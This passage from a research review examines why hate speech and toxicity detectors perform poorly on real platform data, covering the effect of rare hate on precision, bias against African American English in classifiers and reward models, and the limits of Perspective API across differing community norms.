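- the "identity attack" score from Perspective, Jigsaw's commercial classifier;
- two small general language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, which received an instruction but no labelled examples.

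Mean average precision was 9.4% on HateDay, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on the short test sentences of HateCheck. The HateDay mean includes some very weak detectors, and it rises to 19.9% when only the best detector for each of the 12 samples is counted.

The language models did worst in most comparisons, but the scoring put them at a disadvantage. The team asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. This allowed only four possible scores, so the ranking of 20,000 tweets was coarse.

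The best detector averaged 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Scores for French (37.7%) and Spanish (34.1%) were much higher than for English (10.1%), even though far more English training data exists. The table gives results for seven samples and how common hate was in each.

| Sample | Share of tweets that were hateful | Average precision of the best detector |
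|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| German | 1.0% | 19.3% |
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| English | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 30.9% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1% |

Some of these figures are uncertain because they are based on few hateful tweets. The Kenyan sample had only 31, and the 95% confidence interval for its best detector runs from 3% to 15%.

### Precision when hate is rare

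Take a detector with the same error rates as the filter in the OpenAI example, 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. If π is the prevalence of hate, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

If a detector finds 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 5% of the others, its precision on a test set where half the tweets are hateful is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. At HateDay's average prevalence, a sample of 20,000 tweets has 140 hateful ones. The same detector finds 126 of them and also flags 993 of the 19,860 others, so its precision is 126 / 1,119, or about 11%.

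*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) describes a check in which high accuracy also hid missed hate speech. The language model GPT-4o was 97.7% accurate on 133 posts from the social network Bluesky but found only one of the three hateful ones.

### How much of the gap comes from rarity

Average precision is built from precision at different levels of recall, so it also falls when hate becomes rarer. Rearranging the formula separates the prevalence from the detector:

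precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × R / F

If only the prevalence of hate speech changes, the ratio of recall to false positive rate (R/F) stays the same at every threshold. Suppose a detector has a precision of 40% on an academic dataset where 20% of posts are hateful. At a prevalence of 0.7%, its precision would be 1.8%. If 10% of the academic posts were hateful instead, its precision at 0.7% prevalence would be 4.1%. Average precision usually falls less steeply, because precision drops less among the highest-scored posts. Even so, the lower prevalence alone could account for the whole drop in average precision from 40% to 9.4%.

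Even a good detector has lower average precision when hateful posts are rarer. Suppose the scores of hateful and harmless posts follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart. Average precision then falls from about 85% when 30% of posts are hateful to about 22% when 0.7% are.

An earlier study of Nigerian Twitter, *NaijaHate*, allows a check on real data because it tested the same models on several samples. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) trained the models on tweets gathered partly by keyword and partly by searching for tweets an earlier model scored as hateful. One of them, the language model DeBERTaV3, had an average precision of 82.3% on held-out tweets from this collection, of which a little under 30% were hateful. Its average precision was 29.7% on a random sample where only 0.16% of tweets were hateful.

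That is a large drop, but the bell-curve calculation predicts a larger one, to below 10%. The harmless tweets in the random sample were probably easier to recognise, since most ordinary tweets look nothing like hate speech, while curated datasets include many that resemble it without being hateful. In the keyword sample, about a quarter of the non-hateful tweets were offensive, compared with 1.6% in the random sample.

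Differences in how common hate is also distort the comparison between countries. The best detector's average precision was 42.9% in India and 12.3% in the United States, where hate was less than a third as common. Treating the Indian figure as a simple precision and adjusting it to the American prevalence lowers it to about 18%, which removes most of the gap. The same adjustment raises Nigeria's 30.9%, because hate was rarer there than in the United States.

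The headline comparison therefore cannot show how much worse the detectors became at telling hateful from harmless posts. A fairer test would remove hateful posts from the academic datasets until they made up 0.7% of each, then remeasure average precision. The low score on HateDay is still the relevant one for an operator, who has to detect hate at its actual frequency.

### Evidence that the detectors also got worse

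Comparing detectors on the same sample avoids most of the difficulty, because hate speech is equally rare for all of them. The next table gives average precision for three open-source classifiers and Perspective.

| Language | Detector | Academic datasets | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | RoBERTuito | 72.6% | 8.2% |
| Spanish | Perspective | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| Indonesian | DeHateBERT | 90.2% | 3.5% |
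| Indonesian | Perspective | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| German | GAHD classifier | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| German | Perspective | 53.6% | 18.8% |

In Spanish, the open-source classifier lost almost nine-tenths of its score and Perspective lost a third. The ranking of detectors can shift somewhat even if the detectors stay the same, because average precision depends mostly on the very highest scores when hate is rare, but it is hard to explain a reversal this large that way. A more likely reason is that the academic test sets combined all the existing datasets in a language, so they probably included posts that some open-source classifiers had trained on. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that Perspective did well because its developers had optimised it for unfamiliar text.

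The Nigerian study offers stronger evidence. A classifier trained on HateXplain, a dataset of US English posts, had an average precision of 84.2% on held-out posts from that dataset but 0.6% on the random Nigerian tweets. XLM-R, a similar model trained on the study's own Nigerian tweets, reached 22.1% on the same random sample. Because both models were tested on the same tweets, the rarity of hate speech cannot explain the gap between them. XLM-R's training labels also followed the same definition of hate as the test labels, so the gap reflects differences in definition as well as in language.

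The detectors tested on HateDay had trouble distinguishing hateful tweets from offensive ones, which share swear words and insults with hate speech but do not attack anyone's identity. On average, 32.3% of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample were offensive. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones in this top 50 for Arabic, English and Portuguese, and for the US and Kenyan samples.

Keyword-based datasets understate how often detectors will confuse offensive tweets with hateful ones. The Nigerian keyword sample had roughly one offensive tweet for every two hateful ones, while the random sample had ten offensive tweets for every hateful one. A detector that cannot separate the two may therefore look acceptable on the keyword sample but be nearly useless on the random one.

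Other false positives quoted hateful remarks. One tweet, for example, asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others were replies that might have been hateful, but the annotators could not tell without seeing the conversation.

HateDay also differs from academic datasets in who is attacked. Political groups were among the most common targets in HateDay, and accounted for 66% of hate in German, with tweets such as "Greens are vermin". Academic datasets contain much less political hate than HateDay and, in many languages, more religious hate. In 10 of the 12 samples, hate against political groups was over-represented among the tweets that detectors missed.

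For each sample, HateDay measured how closely the targets covered by academic datasets matched the targets on Twitter. Average precision was higher where the match was closer (a correlation of 0.76), but it had no significant relationship with the amount of labelled data. This would help explain why English did so badly. But there were only 12 samples, and the Indian one had both a close match and the most hate, so differences in how rare hate was may account for part of the correlation. The mismatch may also involve concept shift, since someone using a narrower definition would call "Greens are vermin" offensive rather than hateful.

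### A larger audit with a newer model

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of the same day by several of the same researchers. Its annotators labeled 540,000 tweets according to Twitter's own hateful conduct policy. By this standard, 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across the eight languages, less than half the HateDay figure. The change of definition probably explains much of the difference, because Twitter's policy did not list political affiliation as a protected characteristic.

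The team tested GPT-5.1, a far more capable model than the two in HateDay, again without labelled examples. It achieved high recall only with very low precision. No other detector achieved both high precision and high recall at any threshold. The stronger models released since, or a detailed prompt, might do better, but part of the difficulty lies in the labels. Human annotators agree only moderately on tweets near the boundary of hate speech, which limits the score any detector can get.

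The detectors were much better at ranking tweets than at classifying them. The highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets contained about half of the hateful ones. At the average prevalence, only about one in 22 of these top-scored tweets was hateful. With the same recall and false positive rate on a dataset where 30% of posts were hateful, precision would be about 87%. Much of the detectors' apparent failure therefore comes from hateful tweets being rare, and their rankings can still help human moderators.

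### The cost of human review

In the arrangement the researchers recommend, a detector picks out suspicious tweets and people decide what to do with them. The share of all tweets that people must read is

share reviewed = recall × prevalence / precision

In HateDay, reviewing the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would catch 20–40% of the hate in most samples. Reviewing the top 10% would catch 70–90%, except in Turkish, where it would catch 40%. If 0.7% of tweets were hateful and moderators caught 80% of those by reading 10% of all tweets, they would read about 18 tweets for each hateful one they found. In English, 10% of a day's tweets came to 5.1 million.

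A detector suited to the local language makes review much more efficient. On Nigerian Twitter, the best model in the earlier study would let moderators catch up to 60% of hate by reading the 1% of tweets it ranks highest, or about 10,000 a day.

HateDay casts doubt on whether review is feasible at the scale it calculated. The 2026 study reaches a more optimistic conclusion, partly because it counts how many people see a hateful tweet instead of how many hateful tweets exist. It ranked tweets by a combination of their hate score and the likes, replies and shares they received in their first ten minutes, so moderators would see the most widely read ones first.

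In the simulation, the company's reported number of moderators prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across six languages. Staffing did not match need. About 1,000 moderators would prevent a large share of exposure in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a similar result.

The team then estimated the cost of preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech, with moderators paid $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices. For English, the cost was about 1.3% of Twitter's annual global revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 10% under the UK's Online Safety Act. For German, it was about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum fine of €50 million under the German law then in force. Covering all eight languages would cost 7.9% of revenue.

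The comparison with fines shows that a platform could afford the work, though a maximum fine is a weak incentive if regulators rarely impose it. On Twitter, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later, and they were only slightly more likely to disappear than other tweets.

The estimates also assume that moderators act soon after a tweet appears, and they are based on a single day on one platform. Shahi and Majchrzak note that researchers have paid little attention to newer platforms such as TikTok and Bluesky, where the prevalence of hate and the reliability of the rankings could differ. Review is also hard on moderators, because those who work from the top of a good ranking spend their days reading the worst posts on the platform.

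## African American English: from toxicity detectors to reward models

More than 30 million people speak African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and sound system. A speaker might leave out "is", as in "she at the library", or use two negatives, as in "I ain't bothering nobody". A toxicity classifier can penalise people who write this way even when they insult nobody. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the toxicity classifier Perspective. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English.

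### How researchers infer a tweet's dialect

Tweets aren't labelled by dialect, so most of this research relies on a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016. They matched about 60 million tweets to the neighbourhoods they came from, used US census data to find each neighbourhood's racial make-up, and trained the model to associate words with racial groups. For a new tweet, the model estimates how much of the language is typical of each group.

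Sap and colleagues counted a tweet as African American English if that share was above 80%. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, applied a similar cut-off to each user's average across all their tweets. This gave them 1.1 million tweets from users who mostly wrote African American English and 14.5 million from users who mostly wrote "white-aligned" English.

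The method is only a proxy for race, since many African Americans do not write in this dialect online and some other people do. It also relies on word frequencies, so a swear word that is more common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods counts as evidence of dialect. A classifier that reacts to swearing will then seem to react to dialect.

### How often classifiers flag each dialect

Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on each of two Twitter datasets. Thomas Davidson and others collected the first dataset's 24,783 tweets in 2017 by searching for terms from a hate speech lexicon. Antigoni-Maria Founta and others published the second dataset, which has about 100,000 tweets, in 2018. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely annotators were to label it "offensive" in the Davidson data (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the Founta data (0.35).

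In each cell below, the first figure is for African American English or African American authors, and the second is for white-aligned English or white authors.

| Measure | Davidson data, "offensive" | Founta data, "abusive" |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate on held-out tweets, by dialect | 46.3% and 9.0% | 26.0% and 4.5% |
| Average predicted probability on 56 million other tweets, by dialect | 38.7% and 18.5% | 24.6% and 11.4% |
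| Average predicted probability on 5.4 million other tweets, by the author's stated race | 20.0% and 13.5% | 10.8% and 7.4% |

The last row does not depend on the dialect model, because the writers reported their own race in a survey. The gap there is smaller but still about 1.5 to 1.

Accuracy was a misleading measure of how well the classifier trained on the Davidson data handled African American English. It was 94.3% accurate on that dialect and 87.5% on white-aligned English. But about 77% of all tweets in the dataset were labeled "offensive", and the share was even higher in African American English, so a classifier could score well on the dialect by flagging nearly everything.

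Nobody had labelled the other tweets, so comparing their figures assumes that people write equally toxic tweets in both dialects. Davidson and colleagues ran into the same problem when they trained word-count classifiers on five datasets and applied them to tweets from their two groups of users. The classifier trained on the 2017 data called 17.3% of tweets in the African American English group offensive, compared with 6.5% in the other group. Feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled one of the datasets, and its classifier still predicted sexism about twice as often for the African American English group (2.3% versus 1.2%).

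Vocabulary explains part of these gaps. A reclaimed form of the n-word appeared in 2.25% of tweets from the African American English group and 0.15% from the white-aligned group. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing this word, most gaps shrank and some reversed. For example, the classifier trained on the 2017 data predicted hate speech for 57.8% of these tweets in the African American English group and 64.5% in the white-aligned group. But among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on the Founta data predicted hate speech 2.7 times as often for the African American English group, a larger ratio than across all tweets.

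Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran toxic-bert, a widely used public classifier trained on Jigsaw data, on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. It also gave African American English a higher average toxicity score than mainstream English, 0.279 compared with 0.148. Ghimire assumed that every tweet was harmless, so this test has the same weakness as the earlier comparisons.

### Telling annotators the likely dialect

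Sap and colleagues then tested the labels themselves. They collected five annotations of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race directly.

Among workers who saw only the tweet, 42.5% said that a tweet in African American English could be offensive to someone, compared with 33.1% of those who were told the dialect and 30.1% of those who were instructed to think about race. Only the instruction about race made a significant difference to whether workers said the tweet offended them personally.

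Annotators saw the same words in all three conditions, so some of the "offensive" labels depended on what they did not know about the author. The experiment does not show which labels were right. Three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2022 study by Sap and others that also traces part of the problem to the annotators. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

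### Unfamiliar text and biased labels

Covariate shift can make a classifier fail on African American English. If its training data has few ordinary examples of the dialect, it relies on features that signal abuse in mainstream English, such as swear words. The other possible cause is label bias, where annotators marked harmless tweets as offensive and the classifier learned to do the same.

The Davidson data probably has both faults. It over-represents African American English, so a classifier trained on it has seen the dialect. But every tweet contained a term from the lexicon, so the data includes little ordinary conversation in the dialect.

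If the classifier fails because its training data has too few everyday tweets in African American English, the developer should add more. If annotator bias is the cause, the tweets should be relabeled by people who know the dialect or at least know that they are reading it. A dataset with both problems needs both fixes, because biased annotators would label some of the added tweets "offensive", and relabeling doesn't add the missing tweets.

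A developer can tell the two causes apart by asking speakers of the dialect to relabel a test set. A classifier that agrees with the old labels but not the new ones has learned the annotators' bias, while one that disagrees with both has trouble with the text. The 46.3% false positive rate in the table is measured against the original labels, so the classifier made many errors that its annotators had not. The actual rate was probably even higher, since some tweets labeled "offensive" were also harmless.

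### Filtering the data and changing the labels

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested several debiasing methods on 86,000 tweets from the Founta data, using the language model RoBERTa as the classifier.

In debiased training, a helper model that sees only the dialect estimates is trained alongside the main classifier. The helper already accounts for whatever dialect can predict, so the main classifier gains less by using dialect. The developer discards the helper after training. Filtering removes training examples that look too easy, on the theory that a classifier can get them right through a shortcut. AFLite drops the tweets that simple classifiers predict correctly. DataMaps sorts tweets by how confidently and steadily the model learns them, and its most successful version kept only the hard ones. Both filters kept a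 third of the data, so the team also trained a classifier on a random third for comparison.

The last column below is the share of African American authors' tweets that were flagged minus the same share for white authors, measured on a separate set of tweets.

| Method | False positive rate on African American English | Gap by author's race |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
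| Debiased training | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 5.0 points |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 4.3 points |
| DataMaps, hard tweets only | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

Keeping only the hard tweets lowered the false positive rate but left the racial gap almost unchanged, because the rate at which the classifier flagged tweets fell by about 0.9 points for both groups. Deleting two-thirds of the data at random narrowed the gap slightly more.

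Filtering for hard tweets reduced the correlation between dialect and the toxic label only from 0.41 to 0.29, so a classifier could still learn most of the association. Filtering also cannot correct wrong labels. A harmless tweet that annotators marked as toxic may well be hard to predict, and the filter would then keep it with its wrong label.

The team used the language model GPT-3, prompted with four example pairs, to rewrite tweets labeled toxic from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the rewritten version non-toxic, the team relabeled the original tweet to match. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%. The false positive rate on African American English fell by a quarter, and the racial gap fell by about a third.

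Some of this improvement was bound to happen because the procedure only changed labels from toxic to non-toxic, and only for African American English. Even random changes of this kind would have made a classifier flag the dialect less. Better evidence comes from a check of 50 changed labels, in which three of the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes on average. Some rewrites also removed the word at issue, for example by replacing a form of the n-word with "guy".

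Zhou and colleagues advise against relabelling with GPT-3 in practice, because the model was probably trained on little African American English and sometimes generates toxic text. They recommend hiring annotators who speak the dialect. Relabelling lowered the F1 score from 92.3% to 91.6%, but the test labels came from the same annotators as the training labels, so part of the drop may come from correct answers being scored as errors.

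### Seventeen reward models and a translated benchmark

A moderation filter that penalises a dialect removes some people's posts, while a reward model that does so could also change how a chatbot writes to everyone. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters.

The researchers started with RewardBench, a standard test in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse answer. They removed items that contained computer code, which left 1,843, and translated the prompts and both answers into African American English by rule. Ten rules changed the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and ten more changed spellings to reflect pronunciation. Speakers of the dialect had checked the grammar rules in earlier work and judged each at least 91.4% accurate.

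A reward model is correct on an item if it scores the better answer higher. Accuracy on the original items ranged from 70% to 89%. All 17 models were less accurate on the translated items, by 1 to 7 percentage points (4 on average), and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave the PIN when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored the answer higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

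The team next compared the scores of each answer's two versions using Cohen's d, the average difference measured in standard deviations. All 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher on average, with d from 0.44 to 1.03.

They also tested whether the models reward an answer for matching the dialect of the prompt. All 17 still scored the mainstream answer higher, by 0.34 to 0.85, when the prompt was in African American English. The advantage was 0.39 to 0.96 when the prompt was in mainstream English. Changing the prompt's dialect made little difference, since the mainstream answer's advantage was smaller with the African American English prompt for 13 models, but never by more than 0.11. Training a policy model on such scores would favor answers in mainstream English, whichever dialect the user writes in.

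### Why human-written pairs gave a different result

Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets in African American English paired with mainstream English versions. Only six of the 17 models scored mainstream English higher. The other 11 scored African American English higher, nine of them significantly. Values of d ranged from 0.34 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of African American English.

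The translation rules may have created much of the apparent preference for mainstream English, because the reward models may have penalised strange spelling more than dialect. Speakers rated the naturalness of texts produced by the spelling rules at only 3.01 out of 5 on average, and one translated answer contained "uploat" for "upload". Blodgett's dialect model estimated that translation raised the share of African American English in the better answers from 6% to 10%, compared with 39% in the human-written texts. Scoring mainstream answers with a similar number of random misspellings would help to separate the effect of spelling from that of dialect.

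The pairs also differ in which text is the original. In RewardBench the original is the mainstream text, whereas in most of the human-written pairs it is a tweet in African American English that someone rewrote in mainstream English. If reward models tend to score original text above rewritten text, that alone would push the two results in opposite directions.

The human-written test is also flawed, because tweets are not answers to prompts. The team left the prompt empty, and a reward model that learned to judge answers to prompts may score such input erratically. The results also depend on the type of model. Five of the 17 were trained by direct preference optimisation, which produces a chatbot without a separate reward model. Their implied score for a text is how much more probable this training made it. The three strongest leanings towards African American English, from 0.44 to 0.65,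 all came from these models. The 12 ordinary reward models split five to seven, and none had an effect larger than 0.33 in either direction.

These objections weaken the finding about lost accuracy the least. Both answers to a prompt were translated by the same rules, so if a model scores every translated answer two points lower, the difference r(x,a) − r(x,b) stays the same and so does the model's ranking. The finding still assumes that the better answer remained better after translation, and the lost accuracy may reflect difficulty with unusual text in general. The claim that reward models prefer mainstream English is established only for text translated by rule. The finding about steering has the same limit because it uses the same translated answers, so both are uncertain for the way people really write.

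The cause is also unsettled. The dialect model classified very little of the text in the public datasets used to train these reward models as African American English, which is consistent with the models being unfamiliar with the dialect. Annotator bias could also be a cause, and developers publish too little about their annotators to rule it out.

### Newer tests with real speakers and other dialects

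*The Dialect Tax* (2026) tested ten newer reward models (3 to 70 billion parameters) on reasoning problems that speakers of African American English had rewritten. Each model scored the same correct answer to the mainstream and rewritten versions of a problem. The scores differed significantly for eight models, but the direction depended on the task. On average, answers scored higher after the mainstream version for algorithm problems and after the African American English version for logic and planning problems. The effects were small (d of at most 0.25).

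This counts against a uniform penalty, but it does not directly test what Mire and colleagues found, because the dialect changed only in the problem and not in the answer. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the two scores belong to different prompts, and under the Bradley–Terry formula, only score differences between answers to the same prompt are meaningful.

The study also gave the reward models single words or word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Fragments found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than those found only in mainstream texts, such as "Calculate". This was true for Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English as well as African American English. "Calculate" is a poor answer to that question in any dialect, so the result probably reflects meaning as much as dialect. Still, it suggests that the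 models are not simply reacting to dialect words.

Another of its experiments is relevant to the misspelling problem, although it tested language models on solving problems rather than reward models on judging answers. African American English lowered the models' accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while random misspellings and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2, so dialect seems to cause more difficulty than noisy text does.

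Language models show a more consistent pattern than reward models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used 17,479 real tweets and mainstream versions written by another language model. After an opening in African American English, all six models tested assigned a higher probability to the mainstream continuation. This may be because the machine-written versions are easier for a model to predict. When the models had to pick the better continuation, Gemma 3 chose African American English 63% of the time, and another model chose each about equally often.

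The team then added a vector pointing from mainstream English towards African American English to the models' activations. This raised the share of matching choices by 18 to 24 percentage points without retraining, and three native speakers usually judged the resulting text a better match for the dialect. A developer could use the same method on a policy model whose reward had pushed it towards mainstream English.

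Language models now supply many preference labels, and two studies of how these models judge speakers suggest where bias in the labels could come from. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models and found raised negative associations with African American English in nine when the speaker was a neighbour and in all ten when the speaker was a roommate. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models rated people who tweeted in the dialect lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones. Side-by-side comparison amplified this bias, which matters for reward models because preference labels usually come from comparing two answers this way.

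Even with perfect measurements, developers would have to decide what a reward model should prefer. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used mainstream English. Other research found that Black users want to choose when a chatbot uses the dialect. A reward for always matching the user's dialect could therefore be as unwelcome as a penalty for using it. The loss of accuracy is easier to judge, since a user who asks for help in African American English should get an equally good answer, whichever dialect the answer is in.

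## Perspective API: one toxicity score for communities with different norms

Jigsaw has offered Perspective as a free online service to publishers, platforms and researchers since 2017, and will close it on December 31, 2026. A user submits a short text and gets a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Perspective receives no information about the author, the readers or the conversation, so an insult gets the same score between old friends as between strangers. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and argue that it was never fit for the central role it came to play in research.

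### What the score measures

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but its annotators could mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. Whether a comment drives people away also varies between readers. In an experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, people spent less time on social media platforms after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

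The service also scores severe toxicity, threats, insults, profanity and identity attacks. *Topic-driven toxicity*, a study of news comments, lists an early experimental score for how likely a comment was to be rejected under the New York Times's moderation guidelines. Users of that score knew whose norms it applied, but the general toxicity score, which most later research used, has no label identifying whose norms it reflects.

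Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments from Wikipedia, the New York Times and other forums. According to *Conspiracy spillovers and geoengineering*, which used Perspective to study tweets, Jigsaw pretrained large multilingual models on about 4.6 billion messages and then trained a smaller network for each language to imitate them. Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, so outsiders who find a bias can't trace its source.

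Users can easily misread the score. *Topic prediction for tobacco control based on COP9 tweets* interprets a score of 0.7 to mean that 7 out of 10 people would find a text toxic. But Jigsaw scaled the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Even if 0.7 were a correct probability on that dataset, by Bayes' theorem it would fall to about 17% on a site where 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments.

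### From comment sections to language models

Publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built Perspective into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Researchers liked it because it was free, returned scores in a tenth of a second and had more documentation than its commercial rivals. Once enough researchers had used it, others chose it so they could compare results.

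Of the 241 papers, 18 are critiques of Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues sorted the other 223 by use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a baseline in tests of toxicity and hate speech detectors | 83 |
| To grade the outputs of language models | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| To filter the text used to train language models | 29 |

The last three rows cover 140 papers that used Perspective as a measuring instrument, so its errors passed into their findings. Some used it to measure things it was not built for. When other researchers compared its scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of political incivility, the F1 score was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold.

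### Community norms as concept shift

The same words can be an insult in one group and banter in another. For a classifier that sees only the text, moving between such groups is concept shift, because the right label for the text changes. If c is the community and x is the text, the best score the classifier can give is an average over communities:

P(toxic | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(toxic | x, c)

Suppose a phrase is an insult in 10% of its uses in a group that has reclaimed it, and in 90% of its uses elsewhere. If one-fifth of its uses in the training data come from that group, the best single score for the phrase is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would remove the phrase everywhere, and 90% of the removals within the group would be mistakes. Collecting more data with the same mix of communities would only bring the score closer to 0.74.

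In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran Perspective on tweets from prominent American drag queens. Perspective rated many of their accounts more toxic than those of white nationalists. Earlier linguistic research had described "mock impoliteness", in which LGBTQ people trade insults to cope with hostility. Perspective scored such exchanges as if they were hostile.

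The comparison with white nationalists doesn't by itself prove that the scores were wrong, because Perspective measures rudeness and white nationalists can be polite. Hate groups often avoid swearing, both to look respectable and to escape simple filters. The researchers' reading of the tweets is better evidence, since they found conventionally offensive words used with other meanings.

### Twitter's audit of its own model

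Twitter found similar errors in one of its own classifiers, which it used to decide which unpleasant but permitted tweets to stop recommending to people who did not follow the author. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) trained a simple model to predict from a tweet's words whether the classifier had wrongly flagged it. They then read through the 350 words with the highest weights. This let them look for errors without deciding in advance which groups to check.

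These included identity terms such as "gay" and "muslim", reclaimed words such as "slut", words such as "racist" that people use when they object to abuse, country names, and political terms. Part of the cause was how Twitter collected training data. It sent annotators many tweets that the current model had scored high, so for many words the data contained too many abusive examples and too few harmless ones.

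The team added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets containing the affected words, much as Jigsaw had done with harmless Wikipedia passages. The gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring words narrowed from 0.317 to 0.264 on BPSN AUC, the measure of wrongful flagging that Borkan and colleagues used. However, scores improved for some words and worsened for others, and the team could not find out why.

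More examples can teach a model that "slut" is sometimes harmless, but the model still won't know who is speaking. Yee and colleagows acknowledge that it treats a sentence as having the same meaning all over the world. The audit probably also missed some errors, because it counted the majority vote of five annotators as correct. If most of them also mistook a reclaimed word for abuse, the model's error would not have appeared as a false positive.

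### What Reddit communities remove

Reddit shows differing norms more directly, because volunteer moderators in each community, or subreddit, decide what to remove. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) classified more than 51,000 distinct written rules. About 90% of communities had rules on what posts may contain, but only about 20% had rules on divisive subjects such as politics.

Written rules omit much of what moderators enforce, so Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, inferred the standards from moderators' decisions. For each of 97 large subreddits, they trained a separate model on comments, mostly from 2016, to estimate how strongly any phrase predicts removal. Moderators had removed half the comments in the data, so a score near 0.5 means the phrase makes little difference.

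| Phrase | r/politics | r/Games | r/history |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fucked up" | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| "Asian man" | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| "Trump" | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| "Russian" | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

"Russian" scored high in r/politics because users accused one another of being Russian spies. Some differences between communities concern topic more than civility. For example, a gaming forum may remove a polite comment about Trump.

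Classifiers trained on each subreddit's own removals had an average F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.73 for one classifier trained on pooled data. That gap probably overstates the effect of differing norms, because the pooled data came from only 60 of the 97 subreddits. The removed and retained comments also came from partly different months, so mentions of current news could raise any classifier's accuracy.

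ChatGPT, a general language model, scored 0.56 when it was not told the subreddit, 0.70 when given the subreddit's name, and 0.68 when given the official rules as well, so adding the rules did not help overall. On r/fantasyfootball the rules raised its score from 0.32 to 0.48, but the subreddit's own classifier reached 0.82. Kim and colleagues conclude that moderators' actual criteria often cannot be inferred from the stated rules.

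### How often people agree with Perspective

Norms also differ between individuals. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 Americans to each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and all five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. Among comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or higher, the typical rater found only about half to be toxic.

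The team counted "slightly toxic" as harmless, so some of this disagreement is about degree. Some of it is also unrelated to differing norms. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, though every rater called it harmless. When the raters all agree and the classifier disagrees with them, it is probably relying on a shortcut, in this case treating swearing as a sign of toxicity. Of the 100 comments that Perspective most overrated, 82% contained profanity that raters did not mind.

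Ratings also varied with raters' backgrounds. With other traits held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who did not consider it important. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ people as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had themselves been targets of toxic content. The LGBTQ result is compatible with the drag queen study's complaint that Perspective flags too much, because the drag queens were talking among themselves, whereas these raters were judging comments from the general public. The same person may want stricter moderation of comments from strangers than of conversations with friends, which a single cut-off on the score cannot provide.

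### Thresholds for each person or group

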